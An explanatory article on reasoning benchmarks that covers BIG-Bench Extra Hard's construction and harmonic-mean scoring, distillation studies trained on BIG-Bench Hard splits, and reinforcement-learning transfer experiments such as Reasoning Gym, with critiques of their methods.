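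One task, zebra puzzles, comes close to an out-of-domain comparison. The solver uses clues to fill in a grid showing which person has which properties. The designers added useless clues to the grids up to 7 × 7 but not to the 8 × 8 grids. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 36.5 percent on the 7 × 7 puzzles and 52.0 percent on the 8 × 8 ones, and o3-mini scored 55.4 and 74.0 percent. The designers suggest that models may have seen zebra puzzles in training, but not ones with useless clues. The evidence is mixed, because GPT-4o did better on the 7 × 7 puzzles, scoring 37.8 percent on them and 20.0 percent on the 8 × 8 ones.

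### Harder until two models failed

The designers chose two of Google's own models as references. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a general-purpose model, and Gemini Thinking Experimental was a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Both were strong for their time and fast enough to run repeatedly. The designers drafted each task and ran both models on it. If the draft was too easy, they added a new type of difficulty or replaced the task, then ran the models again. They stopped when both models scored below 70 percent.

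BIG-Bench Extra Hard mostly looked only at the scores. One exception was the Boolean task, where the researchers read the model's answers to find out why longer expressions didn't help.

The redesign also repaired some faults of the old suite. In the new geometric shapes task, the designers cut lines into several pieces and added stray lines, so counting "L" commands no longer gives the shape. More cuts alone made the task harder for o3-mini, which scored 58 percent with few cuts and 47 percent with many. The designers also changed the right answer to "ambiguous" for the stories about causes on which human raters had nearly split. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 44 of those 45 questions wrong. The new key is fairer to a model that sides with a large minority, but it requires the model to predict that people will disagree, which is a different skill from judging causes.

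### Why the headline score is a harmonic mean

A plain average lets very good results on some tasks make up for very bad results on others. The designers wanted a general reasoner to do reasonably well on everything, so they chose the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores. For $n$ tasks with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_n$ it is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{a_1} + \frac{1}{a_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{a_n}}$$

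A model that scores 50 on each of two tasks has a plain average and a harmonic mean of 50. A model that scores 98 and 2 also has a plain average of 50, but its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/98 + 1/2), or about 3.9. The low score adds 0.5 to the denominator and the high score only about 0.01, so the harmonic mean depends almost entirely on the low score.

A score of zero would make the formula unusable, and models scored zero on some tasks, so the designers first add 1 to every accuracy. With that adjustment, the second model gets about 5.8.

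The drawback is that a few answers can change the harmonic mean a lot. The *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page of Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of ready-made model tests, reports a task-by-task re-run of GPT-4o from August 2025. The harmonic mean was 7.9 percent, against 6.0 percent in the original paper, but the plain average of the same task scores fell slightly, from 22.3 to 21.5 percent. The rise came from three tasks on which GPT-4o had originally scored 0 or 0.5 percent. In the re-run it got four more of their 600 questions right, and those four answers alone would have raised the original 6.0 to about 8.2. A two-point difference between weak models on this metric therefore means very little.

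### Launch scores from early 2025

These are the main results that the designers published with the suite. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results don't cover current ones. "High" is the setting at which o3-mini reasons longest.

| Model | Type | Harmonic mean (%) | Plain average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 6.0 | 22.3 |
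| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | General-purpose | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | 9.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 6.8 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 44.8 | 54.2 |

Both columns are reported as the suite's results. The designers' preprint leads with 9.8 and 44.8 percent, while the abstract of the *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* paper in the July 2025 ACL proceedings gives 23.9 and 54.2 percent and omits the other pair. Anyone comparing a new score with these needs to know which average it uses.

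DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, shows how much the choice of average matters. On the plain average it beat every general-purpose model by at least 11 points, but on the harmonic mean it scored below both Gemini models. It scored above 75 percent on three tasks and zero on two others, which involved tracking a changing collection of objects and finding meeting times in several calendars. If it had answered 10 of the 200 questions correctly on each of those two tasks, its harmonic mean would have been about 13.5 percent, higher than any general-purpose model's.

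A zero of this kind may not be a failure of reasoning. Several models scored below the guessing rate on some tasks, and the designers found that in most such cases the model had run out of output space and its text had broken down before it gave an answer. R1 scored 1.5 percent on geometric shapes, where guessing would score 6.2 percent. The harmonic mean therefore partly measures whether a model can finish long problems within its limits. This matters in practice, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of logic will misjudge R1.

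### Where o3-mini gained and where it didn't

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o scored 13.4 percent and o3-mini scored 87.3 percent. The designers wanted to know whether reasoning models had an equally large lead on other kinds of reasoning, so they compared the two models on each task. Seven of the 23 tasks show the pattern.

| Task | Guessing (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) | Difference |
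|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 0.0 | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Temporal sequences (meeting times) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.0 | 5.5 | 73.0 | +67.5 |
| Linguini (unfamiliar languages) | 0.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | +1.5 |
| Causal understanding | 38.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Cartoon captions | 10.0 | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Sarcasm | 12.5 | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

In the caption task, the model reads a description of a *New Yorker* cartoon and picks the funniest of ten captions, one from the readers' top ten and nine ranked around 1,000th. In the sarcasm task, it judges whether each of three Reddit replies is sarcastic and must get all three right. If its errors on the three are independent, a score of 38.5 percent corresponds to about 73 percent accuracy per reply, and 24.0 percent to about 62 percent.

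With 200 questions per task, the difference on captions is less than two standard errors and could well be due to chance. In the August 2025 re-run, GPT-4o scored 19.5 percent on captions, which halves the difference. The sarcasm result is firmer because the difference is about three standard errors and GPT-4o still scored 36.0 percent in the re-run.

If o3-mini's extra training consisted mostly of mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, the table suggests that such training carries over well to counting, planning and calculating with new rules, but hardly at all to humour, sarcasm or causal intuition. The designers similarly conclude that reasoning models gain most on formal problems and have made limited progress on "softer" skills.

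However, the comparison can't prove this, mainly because OpenAI has not disclosed o3-mini's training data, which may have included generated puzzles about lists, calendars and invented operators. Developers do train on such puzzles, and *ReSyn* (2026) describes a method for producing them automatically. If o3-mini was trained on them, the big gains would be in-domain, and the table would show only that models get better at the kinds of tasks they train on. The differences also aren't strictly gains, since GPT-4o is not known to be o3-mini's starting point.

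Other explanations don't involve the subject of the training. o3-mini's lead tended to grow with the length of a task's input and the amount of writing it takes, so some of the lead may come from having more room for input and output. The answer keys for humour and sarcasm may also limit the possible gains. The sarcasm key depends on whether the writer ended the reply with "/s", the Reddit convention for marking a joke, and some of those replies may look sincere to any reader. When the designers compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with its smaller sibling Flash-Lite, humour, common sense and causal questions again showed some of the smallest gains, although the two models differ in size and neither is a reasoning model. Sarcasm was the exception, with a large gain for the bigger model. If most improvements to a model raise scores on these tasks only slightly, the small gains from reasoning training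 are weaker evidence that the subject of the training matters.

### The bias from choosing what a model fails

The designers warn that their method biases the suite towards the reference models' failures. In their example, the Boolean task, the reference model might have failed on the long expressions if it had not written Python, and the designers might have settled on those. The task would then have been trivial for any model that does write code. The designers tried to limit this bias by using strong reference models and not tailoring the questions too closely to those models' mistakes.

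BIG-Bench Extra Hard also says that a fair comparison between the reference models and others may not be possible. Gemini Thinking Experimental, a reference model, had a harmonic mean of 20.2 percent, against 44.8 percent for o3-mini. Some of that difference may be real, but o3-mini had an advantage because nobody had adjusted the questions until it failed.

In their defence, the designers point out that the tasks are hard for other models too. DeepSeek R1 scored above 70 percent on three tasks and o3-mini on five (the paper's text gives four, but its table of scores shows five), and no other model they tested scored above 70 percent on any task. This answers the worry that the tasks are difficult only for Gemini, but the choice of tasks still isn't neutral. Once the designers had found that long inputs and invented rules lowered their reference models' scores, they could add those features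 to more of the suite, and models that happen to handle them well rank higher.

The bias matters most for claims about absolute scores. The designers raised the difficulty until scores were low, so 23.9 percent doesn't measure how far the models of 2025 were from general reasoning. A cutoff of 50 percent instead of 70 would have produced a lower score for the same models. Comparisons between task types, or between two models that were not references, are more reliable because they use the same fixed questions. The designers expected the unfairness to the reference models to fade as newer versions replaced them.

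### Scores in 2026

The highest score reported in 2026 appears to be 74.4 percent, from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It is a plain average, so the comparable figure for o3-mini is 54.2, not 44.8. The model, Gemma 4 31B, has open weights and 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Gemma 3 27B, its predecessor of similar size, scored 19.3 percent. Unlike Gemma 3, Gemma 4 has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, which probably explains part of the jump.

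The suite still separates models of this class. The other Gemma 4 models scored 64.8, 53.0, 33.1 and 21.9 percent, from largest to smallest. The two largest models in the family are less than one point apart on AIME 2026 (89.2 and 88.3 percent) but almost ten points apart on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

Contamination is less of a concern for these scores than for many others. Gemma 4's pre-training text ends in January 2025, the month before the suite came out, and Google DeepMind filtered it to remove benchmark questions. Contamination is still possible, since the Gemma 4 report gives no cutoff for the later instruction-training data, and about half of the 23 tasks reuse or adapt older public material, such as problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad.

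Few *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* scores are available for the strongest models. In May 2026, the suite's page on LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed only nine models, all with scores reported by their developers. Gemma 4 31B was first with 74.4 percent. In June 2026, the same model was 43rd on Arena, which ranks models by people's blind votes between pairs of answers. Arena is not a reasoning test, but its ranking makes it likely that many models would score above 74.4 percent, and the suite may already be close to saturation for the best of them. If so, it is repeating the saturation cycle that *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reasoning tests, describes for BIG-Bench Hard.

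Smaller open models have the opposite problem of low scores, which can hide differences between them. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports a plain accuracy of 20.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.1 percent for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. But the scoring program could find no final answer in 58.3 percent of GPT-OSS's outputs, against 4.3 percent of Llama's. Among the outputs that did contain an answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46 percent of the time and Llama about 21 percent. The 46 percent probably overstates GPT-OSS's accuracy, since a model is more likely to finish the easier questions.

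Some low-scoring models can't beat trivial rules. In the *ReSyn* experiments, a model with about 7 billion parameters scored lower than a rule that always gives each task's most common answer. Researchers who use the suite as an out-of-domain test after training, as in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), therefore have to check that a model's starting score is far enough above such a baseline for a change to be meaningful.

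## Fine-tuning experiments that train on one task set and test on others

In 2022 Google's Flan project fine-tuned models on more than 1,800 existing language tasks, rewritten as instructions, and held out BIG-Bench Hard for testing. A higher score on the suite was therefore evidence that the training generalized beyond its own tasks. Distillation researchers later trained small models on four fifths of the suite itself, tested them on the remaining fifth, and took out-of-domain questions from other sources.

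### The BBH-train and BBH-test protocol

The distillation design comes from Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*. They worked in five steps:

1. They split the 6,511 questions at random in a ratio of 4:1, which gives about 5,200 questions for training (BBH-train) and 1,300 for testing (BBH-test).
2. They had ChatGPT, the teacher, solve every training question in writing, using the worked examples from the 2022 study by Suzgun and colleagues.
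3. They discarded every chain of thought whose final answer did not match the key.
4. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the remaining chains.
5. They scored this student on BBH-test and on four out-of-domain sets.

ChatGPT scored 73.1 percent on BBH-test with the same worked examples. If it did about as well on the training questions, the third step removed roughly a quarter of them, mostly the harder ones.

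Some of the out-of-domain sets are much closer to the training data than others. The closest in origin is a sample of 61 other BIG-bench subtasks, with up to 100 questions from each. Some resemble the training tasks (one involves undoing a permutation, which is similar to tracking shuffled objects), while others involve chess or recognising digits drawn in text characters. AGIEval contributes 2,546 multiple-choice questions in English, most of them from American law school and college admission tests. The AI2 science questions come from school exams, with 2,376 in the easy set (ARC-Easy) and 1,172 in the challenge set (ARC-Challenge).

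### Chains of thought against bare answers

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained another copy of the student on the questions and correct answers without the reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent. The guessing rates are based on the number of options listed for each subtask, with free-form questions counted as zero.

| | BBH-test | Other BIG-bench | AGIEval | AI2 science, easy | AI2 science, challenge |
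|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 25 | about 31 | about 23 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Untrained student | 14.8 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 18.2 | 13.9 |
| Trained on answers | 51.5 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 71.6 | 53.7 |
| Trained on chains of thought | 54.2 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Two-step method | 59.4 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 70.6 | 52.7 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 42.7 | 44.1 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 81.1 |

Models trained on chains of thought scored 2.7 points higher in-domain than models trained on answers, but 4.5 to 12 points lower on every out-of-domain set. The in-domain lead is weak evidence of a real difference, because a score near 50 percent on 1,300 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Most of the out-of-domain losses are too large to be sampling noise.

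Dai and colleagues blame spurious correlations between questions and answers. In their example, someone brings a swimsuit to a ski resort, and the right explanation is that they want to swim in a heated pool. A student model can pick this answer by matching "swimsuit" with "swim". Dai and colleagues argue that a student trained in the standard way settles on such a "preset answer" as soon as it has read the question, which narrows the reasoning it then writes.

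Under this explanation, the student trained on bare answers should have been the most vulnerable to spurious links, because it could learn only from links between questions and answers. But it did better on all four out-of-domain sets.

On the other BIG-bench subtasks and on AGIEval, the student trained on chains of thought scored slightly below blind guessing. Bad reasoning alone should lower a multiple-choice score only to about the guessing rate, so a simpler possibility is that some outputs never reached a usable answer. One output, reprinted in a later paper, begins by saying what the answer is not, then calls a woman both the daughter and the daughter-in-law of the same couple, and picks "Master". A student that only has to name an option has fewer chances to make such errors.

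### The two-step objective

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose is called CasCoD (cascading decomposed chain-of-thought distillation). Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the teacher's reasoning and $a$ for the answer, and let $\ell(x, y)$ be the negative log-probability that the student assigns to text $y$ after reading $x$. Standard distillation minimises

$$\ell(q,\; r \oplus a)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. CasCoD minimises

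$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(q,\, r) + \alpha\,\ell(q \oplus r,\, a)$$

The first term trains the student to write the reasoning from the question, and the second trains it to give the answer from the question and the reasoning. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and a value of 0.3 gave the best results. At test time the student also writes the reasoning first and then the answer.

On BBH-test this raised accuracy from 54.2 to 59.4 percent. Averaged over the four out-of-domain sets, CasCoD scored 47.2 percent, against 38.8 for standard distillation and 47.4 for training on answers alone. CasCoD therefore recovered nearly all the out-of-domain accuracy that the student had lost by training on chains of thought, but it did no better there than training on answers alone.

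It is also not obvious why it works. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first part times the probability of the rest given the first part, so

$$\ell(q,\; r \oplus a) = \ell(q,\, r) + \ell(q \oplus r,\, a)$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the CasCoD objective is half the standard one, except that the standard student must learn to write the phrase "Therefore, the answer is", while CasCoD treats the phrase as part of the input. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the objectives are close. Yet at this setting, CasCoD's accuracy on the easy science questions was 71.8 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the standard objective. A version that computed both terms in a single pass did worse than the two-pass version on every test set.

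Something in the implementation must account for this, and there are at least two possible explanations. The code may average each term over its own words, which would give the short answer much more weight, equal to that of the whole chain of reasoning. Or the program may insert the phrase at test time, so that the student always has to give an answer, even when its reasoning has reached no conclusion. That would help most on unfamiliar questions, where its reasoning is most likely to fail, and it fits the standard student's below-chance scores. Counting the outputs in which the scoring program found no answer would test the second explanation.

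Dai and colleagues tested their explanation by prompting each student to answer immediately, treating that as its preset answer, and comparing it with the result of the student's written reasoning. On the other BIG-bench questions, when the preset answer was wrong, the reasoning also failed 79.7 percent of the time for the standard student and 73.3 percent for CasCoD. When the preset answer was right, the reasoning also succeeded 47.5 percent of the time for the standard student and 57.4 percent for CasCoD. They take this as a sign that CasCoD students resist wrong preset answers and make use of right ones. But any student that is more accurate overall would tend to show both differences, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

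CasCoD's out-of-domain advantage carried over to other student models. With LLaMA3-8B, standard distillation scored 66.9 percent in-domain and CasCoD 65.2, but CasCoD led by 87.2 to 69.8 on the easy science questions. With Mistral-7B, standard distillation scored 72.2 in-domain and CasCoD 71.7, but CasCoD led by 83.9 to 68.8 on the science questions. In both cases, anyone choosing between the methods by in-domain score would have picked the one that did worse out-of-domain. The comparisons include no student trained only on answers, so they don't show whether chains of thought help a stronger model out-of-domain.

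### Weak points of the design

A random split puts questions from the same template in both the training and test sets. Each version of the shuffled objects task has 250 questions, so about 200 go into training and 50 into the test, with the same kinds of swap but different names. BBH-test therefore measures how well the student handles new questions from templates it has already practised many times. A student that learned to count "L" commands in the geometric shapes task would also benefit from this on the test.

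Dai and colleagues also used the in-domain test to choose the model. They trained for 15 passes over the data, kept the version from the pass that scored best in-domain, and tested that version on the out-of-domain sets. Picking the highest of 15 noisy scores tends to inflate the in-domain results a little, but not the out-of-domain results. Choosing the version on a separate third portion of the suite would have avoided this.

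Every student in the table scored higher on the easy science set than on BBH-test, although the science set counts as out-of-domain. For the student trained on answers, the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is 51.5 minus 71.6, or −20.1 points. This negative gap shows only that school science is easier than BIG-Bench Hard.

Both gains and final scores mislead here, though gains are usually the better guide. The student trained on answers gained 36.7 points on BBH-test and 53.4 on the easy science questions, which would imply that training on logic puzzles and sarcasm taught it more school science than logic or sarcasm.

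The untrained student's score of 18.2 percent explains much of this. Guessing would earn about 25 percent, so the model was often failing to give a usable answer. BBH-train contains no school science curriculum, so whatever the student knew about the subject came from pre-training. Fine-tuning probably taught it to read a question, choose an option and state it in the expected form. This improvement is real and transfers across subjects, but it isn't reasoning. It also helps explain why CasCoD, trained on an eighth of BBH-train, beat standard distillation trained on the full set by 5 to 7 points on AGIEval and the science questions.

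By contrast, the student trained on answers beat guessing by only about 2 points on the other BIG-bench subtasks, even though they come from the same collection as the training data. ChatGPT itself beat guessing by only 13 points.

### EDIT and CoPeD

Two other methods use the same protocol, and both are designed to learn from wrong as well as right reasoning. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Imitation*, present EDIT (mistake-driven key reasoning step distillation). They observe that most of a chain of thought is routine wording and that only about 4.7 percent of it decides the conclusion. To find that part, they had ChatGPT produce pairs of chains that are nearly identical but reach different conclusions. In one question, two magenta and three silver phone chargers lie on the floor and someone removes everything magenta. The right chain ends with three silver chargers left, and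 the wrong one ends with two.

An edit-distance algorithm marks where the correct and wrong chains differ by finding the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct chains, further training makes the marked words of the correct chain more likely and those of the wrong chain slightly less likely. Shared words get a weight of zero. One control repeats the standard training data until it matches EDIT's in volume, and another gives the standard method all of EDIT's data with a label on the wrong chains. Dai and colleagues report that EDIT beat its baselines in-domain and out-of-domain, and that pairs built around logical errors helped more than pairs built around wrong facts or arithmetic.

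CoPeD (chain-of-thought correctness perception distillation) comes from Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*. It has two parts. In the first, the student learns to answer from correct reasoning and also to rewrite faulty reasoning. The second part gives more weight to training examples on which the student does well. If $L_r$ is the student's loss on the reasoning and $L_a$ its loss on the answer, the weight of an example falls as

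$$L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|$$

rises. The last term is meant to penalise examples in which reasoning and answer don't fit together. But the whole expression equals twice the larger of the two losses. An example with losses of 0.4 and 0.1 gets the same value, 0.8, as one with losses of 0.4 and 0.4, so the weight depends only on whichever part the student finds harder.

These are the scores for LLaMA2-7B:

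| | BBH-test | Other BIG-bench | AGIEval | AI2 science, easy | AI2 science, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 58.5 | 29.5 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 71.1 | 52.4 |
| CoPeD, first part only | 63.1 | 38.3 | 30.2 | 72.6 | 55.1 |
| CoPeD, both parts | 69.8 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 |

The full method beat CasCoD by 9.6 points in-domain and by an average of about 1.3 points out-of-domain. On the two science sets, it tied CasCoD on the easy set and scored 0.1 points lower on the challenge set. Xie and colleagues credit it in their text with leads of 1.5 and 2.7 points on these sets, but in their table those leads are for the version with only the first part. With Mistral-7B as the student, the full method scored 6.9 points below CasCoD on the challenge set.

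The baseline score also changed, with standard distillation of LLaMA2-7B scoring 54.2 percent on BBH-test in the CasCoD paper and 58.5 percent in Xie and colleagues' paper. Xie and colleagues used a higher learning rate and 20 passes over the data instead of 15, which may explain the increase, as may a different random split. The 4.3-point increase is nearly as large as CasCoD's original in-domain lead of 5.2 points over this baseline. That lead is 1.7 points in the newer table. CasCoD's out-of-domain leads shrank less and still range from 4.4 to 9.3 points.

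CoPeD's in-domain score depends on a setting that controls how sharply the weights differ between examples. Xie and colleagues tried five values, which scored between 64.8 and 69.8 percent on BBH-test, and used the best one. As with the choice among training passes, they tuned the method on the same test set they used to evaluate it, which could have raised the reported score by several points.

In a smaller experiment that tested reasoning more directly, Xie and colleagues checked whether the CoPeD student could recognise and fix its own faulty chains of reasoning before answering. Letting it do so made no significant difference to its scores, so it had learned almost nothing about noticing bad reasoning. When the researchers told it which chains were wrong, it corrected 15 to 30 percent of the answers it had missed.

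### From symbolic puzzles to realistic questions

Training on BIG-Bench Hard can teach a model reasoning, wording, world knowledge and answer formats at once, so it is hard to tell which of them transferred. Cao and colleagues, whose number-sequence experiment showed a large in-domain gain but little transfer to one kind of logic puzzle, tried to remove world knowledge from the training tasks. They trained on three generated tasks: number sequences for induction, truth values of formulas for deduction, and the puzzle about reachable conclusions for abduction, which means reasoning backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

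The study used two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and two teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B. It trained the students on each task separately and on all three together, with four methods: updating the whole model, updating a small set of added weights, inserting new layers, and duplicating parts of layers so that the model can route each input to one copy or the other. This produced 64 trained models. The out-of-domain tests were five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective puzzles, logic problems and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia to verify.

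Accuracy rose by up to 14.60 points on a realistic test, but that is the best of 320 comparisons (64 models on five tests), so it is a poor guide to a typical run. Of the 64 models, 50 did better than the untrained student at finding the most likely explanation of a situation, and 41 did better on the logic problems.

The best average over the five tests for each kind of training, in percent, was:

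| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.70 | 70.14 |
| Induction | 57.58 | 69.49 |
| Abduction | 56.79 | 69.34 |
| All three | 56.07 | 69.04 |

Training on deduction ranked first for both student models. It also transferred best between the puzzles, improving induction and abduction in 9 of 16 cases each, while training on abduction improved deduction in 4 and induction in 5. The differences in the table are small, though, with 1.1 points between the top and bottom entries for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama, and each entry is the best result among several methods. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one task for each type of inference, so the advantage may come from the formula puzzles rather than from deduction in general.

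The abduction material was also worse. When Qwen wrote the worked solutions, 19,872 of its 44,000 attempts at the abduction puzzles were empty or nearly empty and had to be discarded. The Llama teacher wrote long solutions but solved only 16 percent of the abduction test questions.

One result suggests that correct reasoning in the training data matters less than expected. On the deduction test, the Llama teacher got 33 percent right and the Qwen teacher 82 percent. Wrong solutions stayed in the training data, so most of Llama's deduction examples were probably faulty. Yet the Llama student did better on the realistic tests after learning deduction from Llama (58.70 percent) than from Qwen (54.79 percent). Cao and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from a teacher whose style resembles its own. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts with invalid reasoning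 worked almost as well as prompts with sound reasoning.

In WinoWhy, one of the five realistic tests, a model judges whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is correct. WinoWhy is also one of the 61 BIG-bench subtasks that Dai and colleagues used as an out-of-domain set. In a 2026 study of BIG-bench tasks it is a training task, so the same questions count as in-domain there.

### Distant tests and held-out BIG-bench tasks in 2026

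*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard as a distant test. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions and answers from chemistry, physics or translation, with no reasoning supplied. They then scored it at three distances: the tasks it trained on, other tests in the same subject, and five tests from unrelated fields. The five are BIG-Bench Extra Hard, two editions of the AIME mathematics competition and two sets of programming problems. These are the average scores for chemistry, in percent:

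| | Trained tasks | Other chemistry | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.34 | 60.19 | 42.22 |
| All layers trained | 59.65 | 57.72 | 33.60 |
| Selected layers trained | 29.61 | 60.20 | 44.03 |

Training every layer tripled the score on the trained tasks but lowered the average score on the unrelated tests by 8.6 points. The loss was much larger after training on physics, which lowered that average to 16.31 percent, and on translation, which lowered it to 6.90 percent. Training only the bottom four and top 16 layers gave a much smaller gain in chemistry and no loss on the unrelated tests. Because the average combines five scores, only one of which is from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it doesn't show how much of the loss was in general reasoning and how much was in mathematics or code.

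This differs from the result for LLaMA2-7B, where training on bare answers was the safer choice out-of-domain, probably because LLaMA2-7B did not reason at length before training and so had no such behavior to lose. Qwen3-8B normally writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but it mostly stopped doing so after full training on bare chemistry answers. The share of its outputs on chemistry questions that contained a complete block of reasoning fell from 87.9 percent to 8.9 percent, and the average length of those blocks fell from 2,476 words to 233.

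The researchers adjusted this trade-off by penalizing drift from the original model's behaviour. As they raised the penalty in steps from 0.05 to 0.5 in chemistry, accuracy on the trained tasks fell from 39.43 to 22.42 percent, while accuracy on the unrelated tests rose from 29.97 to 36.10 percent. Student models distilled from these specialists showed the same pattern.

*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides BIG-bench into training tasks and 28 held-out subtasks. Its method, CoDI, trains one copy of Qwen3-4B to write a strategy for a task, made up of a general rule and a procedure, from three solved examples and without access to the question the strategy will be used on. A second copy, which is not trained further, applies the strategy to the question. Training starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning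 on strategies from a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning.

With three solved examples in its prompt, the untrained model scored 29.33 percent on the training tasks and 53.33 percent on the held-out ones. After training, CoDI scored 64.67 and 63.00 percent. The final scores are almost equal, but the model gained about 35 points in-domain and just under 10 out-of-domain. Wang and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 120 and 18 percent.

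Even the 10-point gain depends on the baseline. The untrained model scored 38.33 percent on the held-out tasks when it had to write a strategy first, and the gain over that score is 24.7 points. If both the untrained and the trained model answer from the three examples without writing a strategy, the score rises from 53.33 to 55.56 percent, a gain of 2.2 points. This last comparison keeps the prompt fixed and comes closest to testing whether the model itself became better at unfamiliar tasks.

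This split puts 16 of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks on the training list and 4 (closing brackets, causal judgement, disambiguation QA and ruin names) among the held-out subtasks. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a separate BIG-Bench Hard score, which rose from 35.56 to 82.22 percent, and describe it as an external check. Much of that rise is probably in-domain. They also call an analysis of five task types out-of-domain, although four of the five, including Boolean expressions and tracking shuffled objects, are on the training list.

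Nearly all of CoDI's improvement, on both the training and held-out tasks, came with the reinforcement learning that followed its supervised stage. After the supervised stage alone, the model scored 31.67 percent on the training tasks and 40.00 percent on the held-out tasks, each only 1.67 points higher than the untrained model scored when writing strategies.

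## Reinforcement learning on one subject, tested on others

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only questions whose answers a program can check, and mathematics, programming and puzzles provide many of them. Researchers therefore train models on those subjects and hope they will reason better about others. The results so far seem to conflict. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on algorithmic puzzles and more than doubled its score in algebra. Hu and colleagues found that 18 models trained with reinforcement learning lost accuracy on average in subjects they had not trained on.

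Most of these studies use the same algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of $N$ attempts at one question, each with a reward $R$ (usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong), GRPO scores attempt $i$ by how far its reward exceeds the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

If two of eight attempts are right, GRPO scores each right one 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, so the choice of starting model matters.

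### Training on generated puzzles

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs, each of which generates questions of one type and checks the answers. Researchers can change the difficulty by adjusting settings such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Because the questions are procedurally generated, a model can't score well by memorising specific questions, though it can still get used to a type of question.

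Stojanovski and colleagues first looked at transfer within a category. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a task they had left out of the same category. These are the results in percent:

| Category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 | +11.7 |
| Algorithmic | 52.3 | 59.7 | +7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 | +6.3 |
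| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 | +2.0 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 | +3.3 |

Each test had only 50 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The gain on algorithmic tasks is about one standard error. Stojanovski and colleagues ran each test three times, but on the same 50 questions, so the repeats don't help if those questions happened to suit the model. In games, 3.3 percent is five right answers in 150, which is weak support for their suggestion that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities. All five changes are positive, though, which would happen by luck only about once in 32 times. Some transfer within categories is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

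They then tested each model on categories it had not trained on. The table gives the starting score in percent and the gain in points after training on each of four categories. Blank cells are pairs with no published result.

| Tested on | Before | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | | +29.1 | | +21.8 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | +7.2 | | +2.9 | |
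| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | −2.3 | | | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | | |
| Cognition | 11.6 | | | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | | −0.8 | |
| Geometry | 0.8 | | +22.3 | | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | | | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Thirteen of the 16 published changes are gains, and several are large. The clearest failure is on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Scores on these puzzles fell by about 2 points after training on algebra or on games. The model trained on algorithmic tasks, which did best elsewhere, has no published result on these puzzles. In all, 13 of the 29 possible pairs of different categories have no published result, so it is unclear how typical the other 16 are.

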